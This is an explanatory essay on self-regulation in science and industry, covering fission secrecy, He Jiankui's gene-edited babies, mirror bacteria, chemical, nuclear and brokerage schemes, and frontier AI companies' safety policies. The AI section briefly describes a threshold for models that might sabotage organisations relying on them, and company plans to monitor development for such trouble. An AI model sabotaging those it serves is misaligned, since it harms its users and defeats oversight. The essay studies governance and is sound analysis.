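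The committee was tested only fairly briefly, because most American physicists soon joined secret war work and hardly any papers reached it after that. It also held back only publication, and several of its supporters later helped build the bomb. Withholding papers gave away information too, since in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. The scientists did eventually get credit for their withheld papers. In 1946 Richard Tolman, an adviser to the Army's bomb project, wrote to the editor of *Physical Review* about releasing research that scientists had withheld during the war (APS News, 2024).

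### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo that will become a child, who can then pass the change on. In laboratory research, which British scientists do under licence, embryos are edited and then destroyed. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington supported the laboratory work but opposed making babies from edited embryos until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. They had no power to stop anyone who went ahead. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, note that the American, British and Chinese academies all had members on the organising committee.

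In early 2017 a committee of the American national academies said clinical trials of heritable genome editing "might be permitted" one day under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". Soon afterwards He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began a trial. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes how he recruited eight couples in which the husband had HIV. His team planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells.

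The children had little to gain. Fertility clinics could already wash the father's sperm to remove HIV, and one of the twin girls born in October 2018 had the edit in only one copy of the gene, so it would not protect her. News of the twins broke on November 26, after a reporter found He Jiankui's entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. A third edited child was born later.

The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) identifies two sets of Chinese rules that already prohibited using gene-edited embryos for reproduction. Ethics guidelines from 2003 banned researchers from implanting genetically modified embryos but contained no penalties. Standards under the 2001 rules on fertility treatment forbade genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, and only approved institutions could offer fertility treatment. The maximum fine for an institution was 30,000 yuan, about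 $4,300. Researchers also needed approval from an ethics committee, normally at their own institution.

China had a ban with almost no penalty attached and relied on local committees to notice breaches, so the case wasn't quite a failure of pure self-regulation. He Jiankui had a form with seven committee members' signatures, which the hospital later said were probably forged. According to *Making sense of it all*, official investigators also found that his team had sent other people to take the couples' blood tests, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

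### Sixty people who knew or suspected

Ryan Ferrell, who handled publicity for He Jiankui, listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before it became public. Several were well-known American scientists.

| Who | What he did |
|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser | Was in the room when the first couples discussed consent |
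| Stephen Quake, Stanford | Discouraged the plan, then advised getting proper ethical approval; answered news of the pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, Nobel laureate | Objected by email and asked not to be "kept in the loop" |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Argued angrily against it for at least half an hour, and assumed he had succeeded |
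| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | Tried over several meetings to slow him down |

None of them is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities before the news broke. Porteus and Hurlbut raised their objections in January 2018, after a first attempt to transfer an edited embryo had failed and about three months before He Jiankui reported a pregnancy. They didn't know the trial had already started, but warning Chinese officials then might have prevented the births.

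David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar and co-chaired the 2018 summit, thought anyone who heard of such a plan should tell someone. Porteus wasn't sure. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), he said scientists have to be able to confide in one another, though he accepted that he could have asked a more senior colleague for advice without betraying He Jiankui's confidence. His worry is reasonable, because people who expect their colleagues to report them will stop asking for advice. But several people had already given He Jiankui good advice, and he had ignored it.

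Other scientists saw the problem before any inspector did, as they had with Berg's planned experiment in 1971. Berg listened to them, but He Jiankui did not, and the Americans had no duty to alert anyone and no agreed person to contact.

Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut without publishing details of its review. Rice investigated Deem, who has since left. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cites a 2022 report by the news site STAT that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

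### A prison sentence, then a law to fit

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that a colleague, Zhang Renli, received two years, and another, Qin Jinzhou, received 18 months with a two-year reprieve. China Daily (2020) adds that He Jiankui was banned for life from research in the field.

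The court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally, because none of them was a qualified doctor. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, many Chinese lawyers thought this stretched the law, which didn't mention gene editing and which prosecutors had mostly used against people offering dangerous treatments. When a ban carries no penalties, the state must either leave a serious breach unpunished or punish it under a law written for something else.

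China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021 and carries a maximum sentence of seven years, China Daily reported. National ethics guidelines issued in July 2024 called any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. Much like the 2015 summit, they also listed conditions under which it might become acceptable, including broad social agreement. Zou and his co-authors considered the guidelines' overall tone more favorable to innovation than that of earlier Chinese policy.

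China's State Council set further rules in its *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect on May 1, 2026. A medical institution that tests a prohibited technique faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those reach 1 million yuan, and loses the right to test new techniques for five years. The people responsible also face fines and a ban from such research for at least ten years and possibly for life.

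For new techniques that aren't prohibited, the regulation is still closer to mandated self-regulation than to licensing. A leading hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve the trial, and the hospital then has five working days to register it with the national health ministry. The ministry can halt the trial, but the hospital doesn't need its permission beforehand. Only routine use of the technique after the trial needs the ministry's approval. Sixth Tone had questioned why a local hospital should be able to approve an experiment as momentous as He Jiankui's, and called for national committees to oversee such work.

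The most useful change may be a little-noticed requirement that health departments publish contact details for complaints, protect the identity of people who report violations, and reward them if a report proves true. A worried colleague in Shenzhen now has somewhere to report concerns, though a professor at Stanford might still hesitate to do so.

### America's budget clause and the new companies

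The United States restricts heritable genome editing by an unusual route, the annual budget of the FDA, which would have to allow any clinical trial. Congress has attached a clause to that budget since late 2015. The 2027 version bars the agency from spending money even to receive an application for research in which someone intentionally gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change, and no such application can take effect (FDA Law Blog, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The House of Representatives narrowly passed the spending bill in June 2026 (Heller 2026, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with ‘modest’ cuts*), and the Congressional Western Caucus listed the gene-editing provision among those the bill retained.

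In one way the clause is stricter than licensing, because the FDA can't approve even an excellent application. But it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. It also prevents the FDA from reviewing safety evidence, so American officials may know less about the technique than the companies do when Congress reconsiders. And it doesn't stop anybody from editing embryos in a private laboratory or taking the technique abroad.

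Several companies are preparing for that moment. In 2025 American entrepreneurs founded businesses to pursue embryo editing, including Preventive in San Francisco, which announced about $30 million in funding that October. Cathy Tie, another of these entrepreneurs, runs Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that her company was testing its gene-repair technique on cells, aiming to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

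These companies have not announced that they are making babies, and the 2015 statement did call for proving safety first. But it also called for broad agreement in society, which a company can't demonstrate in a laboratory. Investors will eventually want a return, and they may not be willing to wait for that agreement. He Jiankui was after fame, according to the court, but he too had talked to people about raising money, and he discussed opening a clinic in China with a New York fertility doctor.

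### Would a moratorium help?

In March 2019 a group including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, all prominent in genetics, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted countries to promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could allow it if it had given public notice, weighed the case openly and found broad support at home. Laboratory research would continue. In May 2025, with companies entering the field, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

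Alta Charo, a law professor who worked on the 2017 academies report, doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, and she was probably right. But he told her at the 2018 summit, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria", and he could not have claimed to comply with a flat ban. A ban might also have made it easier for his confidants to report him, since they wouldn't first have had to judge whether his reasons were good enough.

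Others objected that scientists should be working out how to use the technique properly. The organisers of the 2018 summit condemned the experiment but declined to call for a moratorium, and said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. The technique matters most to the small number of couples whose children would all inherit a serious disease, because they would have no healthy embryos to select through testing. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov, who proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, argued that the decision belongs to parents. The Russian authorities haven't given him permission to try it.

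A moratorium might also add less than its supporters hope. Zou and his co-authors cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing and 70 had policies against it. China already had a rule against it in 2018, and He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Richard Hynes, who also co-wrote the academies report, concluded that self-regulation should support government regulation. That seems right, because scientists can spot a breach but need an authority to report it to.

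### Mirror bacteria

Scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise bacteria built from mirror-image molecules and that nothing in nature would limit their spread, so the bacteria could harm people, animals and plants on a huge scale if they escaped.

On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The warning, quoted by Common Dreams, covered even organisms with built-in safety features. A 299-page technical report accompanied it. Funders were asked to refuse to support such research and scientists to pause it, according to a summary by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

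Several supporters of the warning had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* explains that they, like most scientists who had considered the matter, had assumed mirror life would be harmless because it would barely interact with ordinary life. They changed their minds after discussing it with experts in other fields. This is some of the best evidence for self-regulation in any of these cases, because the researchers gave up an ambition of their own long before anyone could have achieved it.

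Support for restraint on mirror life has spread quickly. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, participants signed an appeal not to create it unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published questions and answers on the danger. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) summarises them as a call for clear limits on organisms that can reproduce, while research on useful mirror molecules continues.

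None of these statements binds anyone. Funders can do more, and The Biologist reports that several in the United States have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The strongest rule so far is the July 2026 ban on American federal funding, which doesn't cover work that companies pay for. No country seems to have made it a crime to create mirror bacteria.

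### The case against drawing the line too early

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory builds mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that complete mirror organisms are still very far off and that broad restrictions could block valuable work on mirror molecules. These molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to attack them. Sceptics also point out that nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, so estimates of how well one would survive outside a laboratory are partly guesswork.

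Supporters of the restraint have a fairly good answer to the concern that it would hinder drug development. The Carnegie Endowment notes that chemists can already make mirror molecules without living cells, and that mirror biology is a tiny part of synthetic biology. Uncertainty about the danger is also a reason to wait, because resolving it would require making the bacteria that people fear.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about where the restrictions will stop. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group, warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently bring mirror life within reach, according to BBC Science Focus. If so, a ban on the final step may not be enough, and scientists will have to decide which earlier steps to give up. Agreement on those will be much harder because they are useful and researchers are working on them.

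### What made agreements hold

The table treats the two fission attempts separately, because conditions changed so much in a year.

| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Edited babies, 2015–18 | Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to break the agreement | Two at the front, a few close behind | Many laboratories, but few journals | Probably many, since the tools were cheap | None yet |
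| Reward for breaking it | Priority, and money for nuclear power | Small, in wartime | Fame, and perhaps a business | Small at present |
| Would others notice? | At once, in print | Usually before printing | Not until someone talked | Uncertain |
| Outside backing | None | National Research Council and journal editors | Chinese rules with weak penalties | Some funders; American policy from July 2026 |

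An agreement could fail even when few groups were able to do the research. The 1939 pact involved the fewest, yet it collapsed in about a week because one group had a strong reason to publish and didn't trust the others. The 1940 scheme covered far more people but lasted, because its backers controlled the journals and physicists could gain nothing from breaking the agreement without publishing in them. He Jiankui didn't need a journal to produce a pregnancy from edited embryos, and the people who might have stopped him relied on persuasion.

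Scientists give up very little, for now, by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate new science, reports that most experts think mirror bacteria are one to three decades away. No group is known to be working towards them, though the EU, the United States and China have all funded projects with that aim, some as recently as 2019.

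Researchers will have more to gain from abandoning their restraint as the remaining steps get easier. That could happen sooner than the estimates suggest if AI speeds up biology, a possibility that *Biological risk from the mirror world* explicitly left out of its forecast of decades. Britain's Parliament made the 14-day limit on embryo research a criminal law when the limit still restricted researchers very little. Governments could do the same for mirror bacteria now, before any laboratory or company has invested years of work and money in them.

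## What happened when industries regulated themselves

Agreements among scientists are hard to evaluate because each is usually the only one of its kind. The evidence on industry schemes is better because economists can sometimes compare hundreds of member companies with non-members over many years. Companies with products to sell also resemble commercial laboratories more closely than universities do. Three American schemes, in chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking, differ greatly in the consequences a member can face for bad behavior.

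### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, according to Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes. By the late 1980s the American chemical industry had become one of these industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the industry's polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

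The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

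King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the emissions that factories must report each year. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of the companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, so the rest could serve as a comparison group.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the smallest spill of each that companies must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each year and branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this estimate, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted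 by their size.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies that didn't, and more of their business was in heavily polluting branches of the industry. After 1990 they improved no faster than non-members. In some tests they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Those stricter tests depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that Responsible Care did no measurable good than that it did harm.

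After 1990, non-members reduced their toxic emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a great success without a comparison group.

King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member could say that it had followed the industry's accepted practice, which was most useful to the companies most likely to have accidents. In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association schemes, using data on more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the schemes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. That fits the theory well, but four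 schemes are too few to rule out other explanations.

### Studies that disagree

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger doubted that the 2000 study had dealt properly with companies' reasons for joining. If struggling companies joined to get help, members might look bad even though the programme was helping them. The data on changes in production were also poor. An early draft of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explained that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

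*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) separates the effect of membership from a company's reasons for joining by looking at the company's other plants. If Dow joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An early draft suggested that struggling companies had been likelier to join, but even after correcting for this, the published version found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar non-members. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's others, which isn't obviously true of a large chemical company.

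The same economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. They think companies had more to gain from safety than from cutting pollution, because safety lowers insurance and liability costs and closer management can often improve it. Cutting pollution may require a company to rebuild its production process, and much of that pollution was legal.

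The 69% figure is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times the accident rate of non-members' plants. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated reduction fell from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66. The benefit may also have faded. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction.

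Responsible Care's managers responded to criticism. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public, but got few full answers. The trade association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the calls in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie of the association responded to the academic findings by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 every member also had to get a certificate from an outside auditor and renew it every three years.

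Many critics had asked for outside certification, but it seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones.

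### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. They feared that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and question managers. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. At a private annual meeting, chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, which embarrasses those near the bottom. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting them.

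The industry's self-regulation is backed by government licensing. Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

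Nuclear operations improved greatly. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but less than one a year by the late 1990s. Rees gave INPO much of the credit, but the NRC had also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after the accident. Companies also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, because they lose a lot of money whenever a reactor stops. They all joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare them with non-members, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in other concentrated industries.

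The best evidence on INPO's effect apart from the NRC's comes from Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management INPO criticised for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it closed the plant. The following year INPO sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO had understood the problem early, but it had little influence over a stubborn company until the NRC acted. It may have achieved more on its own at plants whose managers cared what their peers thought.

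INPO and the NRC can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both organizations had been inspecting the plant while the damage grew.

INPO doesn't publish its grades. In 1992 campaigners lost a lawsuit to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. Confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but people who live near a reactor can't find out what the industry's own experts think of it.

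### FINRA and the stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 of their workers. Firms that trade shares for the public must join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals from the firms and brokers it punishes. People from outside the industry also hold most of the seats on FINRA's board, so it is self-regulatory only in a loose sense.

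FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms. It can also bar individual brokers from working for any member firm. It can bar a broker just for refusing to hand over documents, which gives its investigators much of the power of a subpoena.

FINRA imposed roughly $60 million in fines in 2024, down from nearly $90 million in 2023. In March 2025 it fined Robinhood, which runs a popular trading app, $26 million and ordered it to pay customers $3.75 million. Robinhood had already paid FINRA's largest-ever fine, $57 million, in 2021. The 2025 fine equaled about three days of the company's 2024 revenue, so it may not have been much of a deterrent.

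Critics of FINRA's leniency have good evidence. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA had the power to remove more of these advisers. It also published the records that let outsiders discover the problem, which INPO would not have done.

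FINRA has missed large frauds too. Between 2003 and 2005, several people warned it or its predecessor that Allen Stanford's bank might be selling fraudulent investments, but the fraud continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. The SEC, a government regulator with more power, had also received warnings about Stanford and did no better.

Some brokers have the opposite complaint, that a private body shouldn't be able to destroy a business. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked this, ruling that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that the SEC must have a chance to review an expulsion first. FINRA can still expel firms, but its most serious penalty now depends more directly on the state.

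### Which companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these factories had made such promises under a government policy that offered lower penalties to companies that found and reported their own violations.

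Factories were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Managers who volunteer may mean what they promise, while those who promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger passes. Regular inspections keep the subject on everyone's mind. Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their word, so self-regulation worked worst where the public needed it most. Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

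The finding about threats complicates the lesson many people draw from Responsible Care, that self-regulation needs harsher penalties. Responsible Care was itself a response to public anger and the prospect of new laws. A threat may be enough to make an industry write a code, but getting companies to follow it requires someone to keep checking.

### What separates the schemes

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA |
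|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | In theory, but all joined | Not if it deals with the public |
| Who checks? | Mostly the company itself | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | FINRA's examiners |
| What is the worst penalty? | Expulsion from a trade association | Closure of the plant, by the NRC | Expulsion from the business |
| Did conduct improve? | Pollution no faster than elsewhere; accidents perhaps | Greatly, with federal regulation improving too | Unknown, for lack of non-members |

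In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that successful schemes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The certification studies suggest that the checks also have to measure the right thing. INPO's inspectors watch people run a reactor and know from experience how the work should be done.

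Self-regulation also works only if membership is hard to give up. A chemical company could leave its trade association and keep making chemicals, so the association could never demand much of its members. By contrast, a brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public.

### From reactors to laboratories

Research laboratories can fear each other's mistakes, as the companies that founded INPO did. After the accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, officials stopped funding certain virus projects at institutions that had no part in the accidents. Careful laboratories therefore have a selfish reason to want careless ones inspected.

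But INPO had unusual advantages. It had few members, and in its early decades most were regulated monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their methods freely. Laboratories racing for a discovery or a product have reasons to keep out inspectors from rival institutions. Reactors also run in much the same way every day, and their frequent small faults give early warning of trouble. A laboratory may run a dangerous experiment only once, before anyone has agreed on how to do it safely.

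FINRA's model would be easier to copy in one respect, because a law could require every laboratory doing certain work to join an inspecting body, whoever paid for the research. A voluntary body, such as the one AI companies are planning, would have to persuade laboratories to join, including those it most needed to restrain. Inspection would be harder, though, because FINRA's examiners can check a broker's records against its customers' accounts, while an experiment often leaves no record outside the laboratory.

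A federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, and those reports let outsiders discover that the program wasn't reducing pollution. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be impossible for most dangerous research today because there are no comparable accident reports. NIH's draft policy would change that only for institutions that receive its funding.

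## The safety policies of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began regulating themselves before any law required it. Their models could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and might also do harm that nobody asked for. Each leading company has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. State laws now require some of this, but the companies still write the frameworks and mostly judge their own compliance.

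### From threshold to decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a version of that framework that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets thresholds for four dangers. The first is that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that it might help expert teams design new ones. The third is that it might sabotage an organisation that relies on it. The fourth is that it might speed up research, especially AI research, so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached the fourth threshold, so that threshold is the best one to follow through the policy.

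Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, which together work like a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the company would make two normal years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

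Next, staff test the models. But the models now do so well on Anthropic's best research tasks that staff can learn little about their limits from the results, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment. Staff therefore have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to count the days.

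At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep full records of its AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It also plans to test how its models behave and to explore ambitious ways of keeping the best-equipped thieves from stealing the models. The policy also lists stricter precautions that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to take alone. A company following that list would have to make a strong argument that not even a powerful state or its own chief executive could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

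Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to continue developing or releasing models. They report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the world dangerous anyway.

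The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, whereas Parliament last made major changes to British embryo law in 2008.

Nobody outside the company can refuse permission under Anthropic's policy, and the policy sets no fixed penalty for a breach. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. This is an improvement on the He Jiankui case, where the scientists who knew about his plans had no agreed person to tell, but the reports go to Anthropic's own executives and directors. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

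### Promises to governments, and later changes

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that seven companies made to the American government in July 2023. The companies said they would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and report publicly on what the models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed that September, when the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

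None of these promises defined when a model would be too dangerous to build. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company would choose its own limits. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025, but several companies missed the deadline.

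Anthropic had already made a similar promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the 2023 policy the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to the policy since then in an online version history.

| Version | Change | Looser or tighter | Anthropic's explanation |
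|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time between tests went from three months to six | Looser | Avoids rushed, lower-quality tests |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons | Tighter | Clarifies when models need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | A minor revision |
| February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do; regular risk reports added | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure | A lone pause could put the least careful developers in front |

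The first change followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems likely. But after finding that it had missed a deadline, it doubled the time allowed, and a company that answers to nobody else can loosen a more important rule in the same way.

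The February 2026 change was much bigger. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the problem of the careful laboratory that gives up its gain without making the public any safer. The argument is reasonable, but by its own account Anthropic had not yet faced that situation, so it dropped the promise before having to keep it. The Seoul promise, which Anthropic had also signed, made no exception for rivals' conduct.

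Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had also made an exception for competition in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change. These exceptions apply when competition is strongest, which is also when a promise to hold back would matter most.

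Some later changes made Anthropic's policy stricter. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewer.

### Scores for 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored every company that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

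The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

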